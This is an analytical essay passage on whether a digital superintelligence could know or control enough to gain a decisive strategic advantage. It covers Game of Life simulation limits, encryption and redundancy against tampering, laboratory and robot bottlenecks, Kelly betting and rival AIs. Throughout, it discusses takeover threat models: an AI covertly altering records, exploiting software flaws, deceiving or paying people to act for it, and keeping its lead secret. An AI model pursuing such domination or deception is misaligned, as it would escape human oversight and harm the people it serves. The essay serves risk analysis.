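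Knowing a world's present state also doesn't always reveal its future. Bartle (2020) argues in *How to be a god* that the gods of a world with genuine chance aren't omniscient, because they can't save its state and work out what will happen next. But programs often get their random numbers from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The game EVE Online, for instance, generated its universe from the seed 42. A simulator that keeps the seed can replay every chance event exactly. It can't do this with visitors, whom Bartle says the gods don't control, and who could defy any prediction they heard.

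### Setting every bit

Even in a world with no visitors and no random events, the simulator may have to run the world to find out what its own changes will do. Redden's example, the Game of Life, is simple enough to show why. The mathematician John Conway devised this grid of live and dead cells in 1970.

Suppose the simulator draws a horizontal row of three live cells on an empty grid. The middle cell survives because it has two live neighbours, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle one have exactly three live neighbours, so they come to life and the row becomes vertical. At the next step it becomes horizontal again. The table shows what happens to rows of other lengths.

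| Live cells in the row | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both die at the first step |
| 3 | The row alternates between horizontal and vertical forever |
| 4 | After 2 steps, it becomes a ring of 6 cells that never changes |
| 5 | After 6 steps, it becomes four separate rows of 3, which keep alternating |
| 6 | It grows to 16 cells, but everything is dead by step 12 |

Each starting row has one more cell than the row before, but the results follow no obvious pattern. The R-pentomino, another arrangement of only five cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle down.

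No general method can determine whether a given pattern in the Game of Life will die out. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) notes that patterns in Life can carry out any computation, and MIT's *The Game of Life (Conway)* describes the question of which patterns die out as equivalent to the halting problem. Wolfram Science gives examples from a similar world whose cells have four possible states. One pattern dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017, while the fate of two others is still unclear after a million steps.

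The simulator can settle many cases by running them. On a finite grid, as with any program that has limited memory, a long enough run always gives an answer. But even a 20-by-20 grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, so the wait could be very long.

### Getting the history it wants

A simulator that wanted a whole history to follow a plan could overwrite every cell at every step. For a grid of a million cells and a history of a million steps, this means writing 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. The rules would then no longer determine what happens, so the result would be a film of a world rather than a simulation.

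If the simulator lets the rules produce the history, it can choose only the starting state. With N two-state cells and T steps, there are 2ᴺᵀ possible sequences of states, but at most 2ᴺ of them obey the rules, because each starting state leads to only one history. The simulator can get roughly the history it wants only if one of these is close to it and the simulator can find it.

Working backwards from a desired ending is hard even for a single step. The state of a 10-by-10 square depends on the previous state of that square and the cells around its edge, 144 cells in all. Those cells have 2¹⁴⁴ possible earlier states, or about 2 × 10⁴³. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ states a second would need about 7 × 10¹⁷ years to try them all.

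Salo and Törmä proved that deciding whether a finite pattern of live cells in the Game of Life has a predecessor is NP-complete. They did this by building logic circuits out of Life patterns. A strip of live cells, two cells wide, acts as a wire. Its predecessor can take three repeating forms, two of which stand for 0 and 1. Other patterns act as logic gates. The complete pattern has a predecessor exactly when some set of inputs satisfies the circuit.

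Many real cases are much easier. *Cultivating the Garden of Eden* (2022) describes a standard search that works backwards cell by cell and tries another option whenever two choices conflict. More recent searches use SAT solvers, programs that look for ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Salo and Törmä report in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022) that these solvers readily find predecessors where other programs often fail.

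Some Life patterns cannot appear after a certain number of steps, whatever the starting pattern. In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a pattern that has a predecessor but whose predecessors have none, and nobody found one until 2016. The 2022 paper proves that for any number n, some pattern can have a history of n steps but not of n + 1. One of its examples can appear up to 28 steps after a Life world begins, but never later. The simulator can still paste that pattern into the grid at step 1,000, but only by breaking the world's laws. Inhabitants who knew those laws and the age of their world could work out that somebody had interfered.

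Bostrom suggests that if simulated people noticed an anomaly, the simulator could easily edit their brains. Bartle's 2022 book gives a reason to doubt that this would always be easy. He imagines a god who makes everyone believe that the number four doesn't exist, so people who count their fingers get to eleven. If the god blocks that thought, they notice that 40 ought to be divisible by ten but isn't. If the god blocks that too, they invent a number to fill the gap. Bartle thinks the god would have to remove the whole idea of number, and that people would promptly reinvent it. Removing one person's memory of a brief glitch might take far fewer corrections.

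Saved copies may be more useful than edits. Bartle mentions that a simulator could save a world regularly and reload it whenever something unwelcome happens. Suppose the simulator's plan depends on 20 events, each with an even chance of going the right way. If it reran the whole history with new random numbers each time, it would need about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average. If it saved the world after each success and reran only the next event, it would need about 40 short runs on average. Saving helps much less if the simulator finds out only at the end that an early event ruined the plan. Anyone born after a save would also cease to exist when the simulator reloaded it.

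### Digital systems that belong to others

A digital mind can't reload the world outside its simulations, and others own most of the computers there. To have bit-based omnipotence, it would need to be able to write to all of them, with or without permission. *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (Bartle, 2006) describes a growing view among lawyers that the developers of virtual worlds are the governments of those worlds but remain subject to the laws of real governments.

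Encryption can protect data from changes as well as from readers. Suppose a doctor signs a prescription with a secret digital key. If the hospital mind alters the dose, the signature no longer matches, and the mind can't produce a new one unless it steals the key or breaks the encryption. It could delete the prescription much more easily than forge one. No program can directly change a backup disk that the hospital keeps unplugged in a safe.

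Copies make changes harder too, but only if the systems holding them differ enough. Suppose ten organisations keep the same register and compare their copies every night. If the mind has a 10% chance of secretly altering each copy, and these chances are independent, its chance of altering all ten is one in ten billion. But if all ten organisations use the same software, a single flaw could let the mind alter every copy, and its chance of doing so might be close to 10%.

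AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in real software, and defenders use similar systems to find and repair them. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a 90% chance of finding any given one. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The chance that this happens with at least one of the 20 is

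1 − 0.91²⁰ ≈ 85%.

If the defender finds 99% of flaws, the figure falls to about 17%. A defender who is only as good as the attacker will therefore often fail to protect a particular program. But to control every system, the attacker would have to succeed against each one, and keep succeeding as the owners noticed the changes and restored their backups.

### Hardware and upkeep

A digital mind also needs matter to exist, so no amount of power inside a simulation would protect it from having its computer switched off. Bartle's 2011 talk imagines giving a character from a virtual world control of a robot in ours. The character could then walk up to the computer that runs its world and switch the computer off.

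Large computers also need constant repair. Meta reported in 2024 that the training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware problems caused most of the interruptions. Software handled almost all of them without much human help, but it can't replace a broken chip. A site like Colossus 2 also needs more than a gigawatt of electricity, so it depends on power stations and the people who run them. To survive without people, a digital mind would need machines to do all this work, and others to make and repair those machines.

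### Robots and laboratories

Physical processes don't speed up when a digital mind thinks faster. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes takes ten hours to produce a billion descendants. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would experience those ten hours as more than a year. If a research project takes four months of thinking and eight months of experiments, making the thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from twelve months to slightly more than eight. To save more time, the mind would have to run experiments in parallel or choose them well enough to need fewer.

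Automated laboratories can help with the first. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which the language model GPT-5 designed about 36,000 reactions for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them in six rounds, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. Each round could include thousands of reactions, but the model could use the results only when planning the next round.

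Other kinds of experiment are slower and fail more often. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders to make new materials. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and that 37% of them produced the intended compound. By their count, it eventually made 41 of its 58 targets. Other chemists disputed that count, partly because they thought the automated analysis had misidentified some of the products. Newer laboratories may well do better, but faster robots alone wouldn't correct such mistakes.

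Robots have also begun to do some factory work. In November 2025 the company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW car factory in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. The forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. Loading the same kinds of part in the same place is much easier than repairing a power station, where each fault may be different.

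Small error rates matter more in long tasks. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. If it can notice each failure and try that step once more, its success rate rises to about 99.5%. But some failures make a second try impossible, such as dropping the only sample.

A digital mind could also get people to act for it by persuading, paying or deceiving them. People can do most of the work that robots can't, but they work at human speed and may refuse. Once the hospital mind has traced a faulty batch of hip implants to forty patients, it can write to all of them within a second. But one surgical team replacing four hips a day will need ten working days to treat them, if all forty agree to the operation.

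## Would an advantage short of omniscience be decisive?

Whether a digital mind could know everything is a separate question from whether it could know enough more than its rivals to prevail. If two rival minds both need a surgical team that takes ten days to replace forty hips, both must wait, however much they know, and neither gains on the other. But a mind that can forecast a hurricane's path three days ahead, when everyone else can manage only two, has an extra day to buy up the generators that hospitals will need, whether or not anybody could ever forecast three weeks ahead.

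Knowing more doesn't always help, either. A mind that knew every possible game of noughts and crosses would still only draw against a child who made no mistakes.

### How large a lead is decisive?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for an AI to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2018, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*). The size of the lead needed depends on the rivals. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from every later attack.

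The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group within the country would have struggled to.

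Their other example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also cites the conquistadors to argue that strong superiority in one or two respects may be enough. Members of the reading group objected that the Spaniards also had help from disease, hostages and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, replied that an AI could have human allies too, and might come to power by advising one side in a war.

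The Spanish conquest of Mexico supports the claim that a decisive advantage doesn't require anything like omniscience, since the Spaniards didn't win by knowing more about Mexico than the Aztecs did. It is weaker evidence that greater intelligence would be decisive, because steel, horses and immunity to smallpox aren't forms of intelligence.

An AI might also gain control without a contest. Sotala imagines one that officially only advises a company. If its advice has never been wrong, the managers may not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

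### Room above human ability

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task that no mind could do much better than humans. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that no mind could do them well. Their investigation is about the second kind.

One reader of the post, probably the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, thought it conflated two questions, since a mind could be far from omniscient and still far more capable than people. His example was software that imitates ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people, who work together at 100 times human speed and control trillions of robots. Such software would do as much thinking as 10¹⁵ people, about 125,000 times the number now alive.

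Nobody could build this with today's chips. Bostrom's estimates for a single brain imply that it would take between 10²⁹ and 10³² operations a second, and even the lower figure would require almost 70 million data centres like Colossus 2. But physics doesn't rule it out. If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit, 10²⁹ operations a second would need 290 megawatts, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 can draw.

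Another reader argued that clever people have limited influence over others mainly because people nearly as clever would stop them. If so, we can learn little from human experience about a mind without near equals. But if ten companies each ran Byrnes's ten trillion workers, all ten would be far above human ability and none would have a decisive advantage.

### Larger simulations and faster learning

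Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives reasons to expect AI to use some of this room. When experts meet an unfamiliar problem, they imagine how it might develop. Gary Klein found that these mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps.

In one of Klein's cases, a professor forecast fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by thinking about inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less expert people considered two of these factors and relied mostly on their political views. The professor's main mistake was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did. It probably rose more slowly because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. An explicit model would have let him add the government's caution and make a better forecast next time.

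Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so Sotala thinks an AI could run much larger simulations than any expert could. It could also research several parts of a question at once. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did better when they worked in teams and shared what they found, even though each had to read much of the same material.

Considering more factors also creates more ways to be wrong. Three factors form three pairs that can interact, while a thousand form 499,500, and the mind needs evidence about every pair it includes. Sotala argues that considering slightly more factors might be enough, because superforecasters saw much further ahead than others without considering vastly more. That may be so, but they might equally have done better because they judged the same few factors better.

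A mind also has to learn which patterns to look for. Daniel Kahneman and Klein concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition only where reliable cues exist and the expert has had prompt feedback. Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well, while predicting the price of a single stock hardly meets them. Poker and warfare are uncertain, but good decisions still improve the odds of success. Sotala adds that better tools can make a subject more predictable, as meteorology did for the weather, and that an AI could get much of its feedback from records. Chess players learn this way when they guess a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then check it.

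Sotala accepts that no mind could make one plan that covers every possibility. Chess experts can't plan a whole game from the first move either, but they beat novices by responding better to each position. He concludes that an AI could plausibly take over within days or weeks. His argument shows only that the limits of prediction don't rule out a takeover. He leaves aside how other AI systems might detect and resist the attempt, which could well decide whether it succeeds.

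### Do long plans pay?

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) makes those other systems central to its argument. It distinguishes AI with short-term goals, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, from AI that plans over years. A long-term AI that tried to take over would face people assisted by short-term AIs working as engineers, analysts and security experts.

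They compare two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second to have little or no advantage, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate long-term plans to work. The advantage of a sophisticated forecast over a simple one shrinks as the time horizon grows.

Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman say, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

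Other data suggest that extra ability continues to help. In a long-running American study that Sotala cites, 19% of people whose childhood test scores put them in the top 0.01% later earned patents, compared with about 1% of the general population. Earning a patent takes the kind of work that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well, so this finding is compatible with theirs. Neither finding provides much evidence about a mind outside the human range. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, so they would have to show that none does.

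They also thought long-term AI would be hard to train. If a system gets its reward only at the end of a 1,000-step task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1 in 23,000 attempts will succeed, so the system will have very few successes to learn from.

Part of this has held up well. AI's most striking results of 2026 were mathematical proofs, which a computer can check line by line. The essay's picture of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is out of date. Reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games in 2022, but developers have since used it to train language models to solve mathematical problems and write software. Agents now work for days on one problem, which suggests that they can often recover from dead ends. The claim about plans that take many years remains untested because today's models are too new.

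Chess shows how people with AI tools might fall behind AI working alone. Teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but in 2014 the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older program, lost to the newer program Stockfish by 3.5 points to 0.5. In Go, by contrast, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program of superhuman strength in 2023 by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

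Weaknesses of this kind may be common. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with errors that few people would make, and they reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. A mind could therefore be far ahead in most respects and still lose to a weaker rival that exploited one of its weaknesses.

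### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess at few real-world intellectual tasks. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people, especially teams with simple tools, are already close to the limit in both.

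In reply, the AI Futures Project accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there is a limit but sees no reason to place it at the human level. Someone in 1980 might have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting, someone in 2010 individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 teams of superforecasters. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

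*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. This seems premature for forecasting, because superforecasters still outperformed language models on ForecastBench in late 2025, and the prediction fails only if models do much better than superforecasters.

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. They rightly point out that participants in many tests had nothing to lose by being persuaded, and that in one of the tests where they did, they only gave up a £20 bonus to charity. But in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported an experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers while a language model or another person tried to influence them. The human persuaders were also paid for success, but the model was better at steering participants towards wrong answers, which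 reduced the participants' earnings. The sums were small, and the participants didn't realise that the advice would cost them money. Persuading someone to do something they know is dangerous is much harder.

Their broader prediction has held up worst. Mathematical research is a real-world intellectual task, and in 2026 AI solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, often with very little human guidance.

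### How close are the rivals?

A lead in time matters more when progress is fast. Suppose two projects improve along the same path, with their capability doubling every d months, and one is L months ahead. The leader's capability is then

2^(L/d)

times its rival's. The table shows what a six-month lead would be worth.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
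|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | 67 million times |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. Bostrom argued that if an AI went from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, even a much shorter lead would probably be decisive. If the change took decades, rivals would have time to catch up. Grace noted that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar rate.

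In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would produce about a trillion dollars' worth of output, less than the world spends on its armed forces. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of the world economy. Another reader replied that the project could steal resources, or concentrate on a small target such as a few armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a rich company's assets by force. He saw more danger in a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research ability quickly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's wealth could end up with 90%.

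The leading companies seem close together for now. OpenAI and Anthropic announced some of their main results about the limits of computing at almost the same time. But companies choose when to publish, so one could still have a larger lead in unreleased models.

### Trading and drug trials

Even a small lead can be valuable if the holder can use it often. Suppose the mind knows that an event has a 65% chance, while other traders think the chance is 60% and will bet at those odds. The mind should stake 12.5% of its money on each bet, according to a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. Its money will then typically grow by about 0.5% a bet. Ten such bets would earn it about 5%, but a thousand would multiply its money almost 200 times. There are only a few major elections a year to bet on, while a stock exchange offers thousands of chances to trade every day, and the mind would soon learn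 whether it was right about each trade.

A trader may be able to profit just by learning of a factory fire one second before everyone else, without predicting what the company will be worth in ten years. A digital mind's profits would have a limit, though, because its own orders move the price, and other traders will stop accepting bets they keep losing. Its rivals also have software. When a member of Grace's reading group imagined an AI competing with a human trader, another replied that the realistic opponent was a person with a specialised AI.

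In medicine, the mind would mostly have to wait for trials, however quickly it designed a drug. To learn whether a treatment helps people live another five years, doctors have to follow them for five years.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed such delays in a 2024 essay on what intelligence can and can't speed up. The limits he listed were the slowness of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of chaotic systems, laws and habits that people won't change quickly, and the laws of physics. He expected a capable AI to find ways around some of these over time. For example, many drug trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and large benefits are easier to detect. In a simple trial, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter, so an AI could save more time by choosing better drugs to test than by thinking faster.

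So far, the evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's list. AI advanced fastest in mathematics, which needs no experiments or new measurements. Claude's CRISPR-like system and the AI-assisted theory of quantum gravity still need to be tested in experiments. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

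A small lead can still be valuable when trials are slow. The first company to file for a patent may get years without competition, even if it was only a week ahead. But it has to publish the invention and rely on courts to protect it, so its advantage depends on the institutions that a dominant mind would have to overcome.

### Keeping the lead secret

Without a patent, an advantage in knowledge lasts only until others learn the same thing. Ideas are often much easier to copy than to discover. Barak and Edelman point out that undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years of science to discover. A rival may also gain a lot just from learning that something is possible, because it then knows which problem is worth working on.

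Using a secret can give it away. If the hospital mind could break a widely used code, it could read its rivals' files until they noticed and switched codes. In the Second World War, the Allies could read many German messages but had to avoid revealing this. Before attacking a convoy they had found by codebreaking, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it so the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. When they couldn't arrange a convincing explanation, they sometimes had to let a target go.
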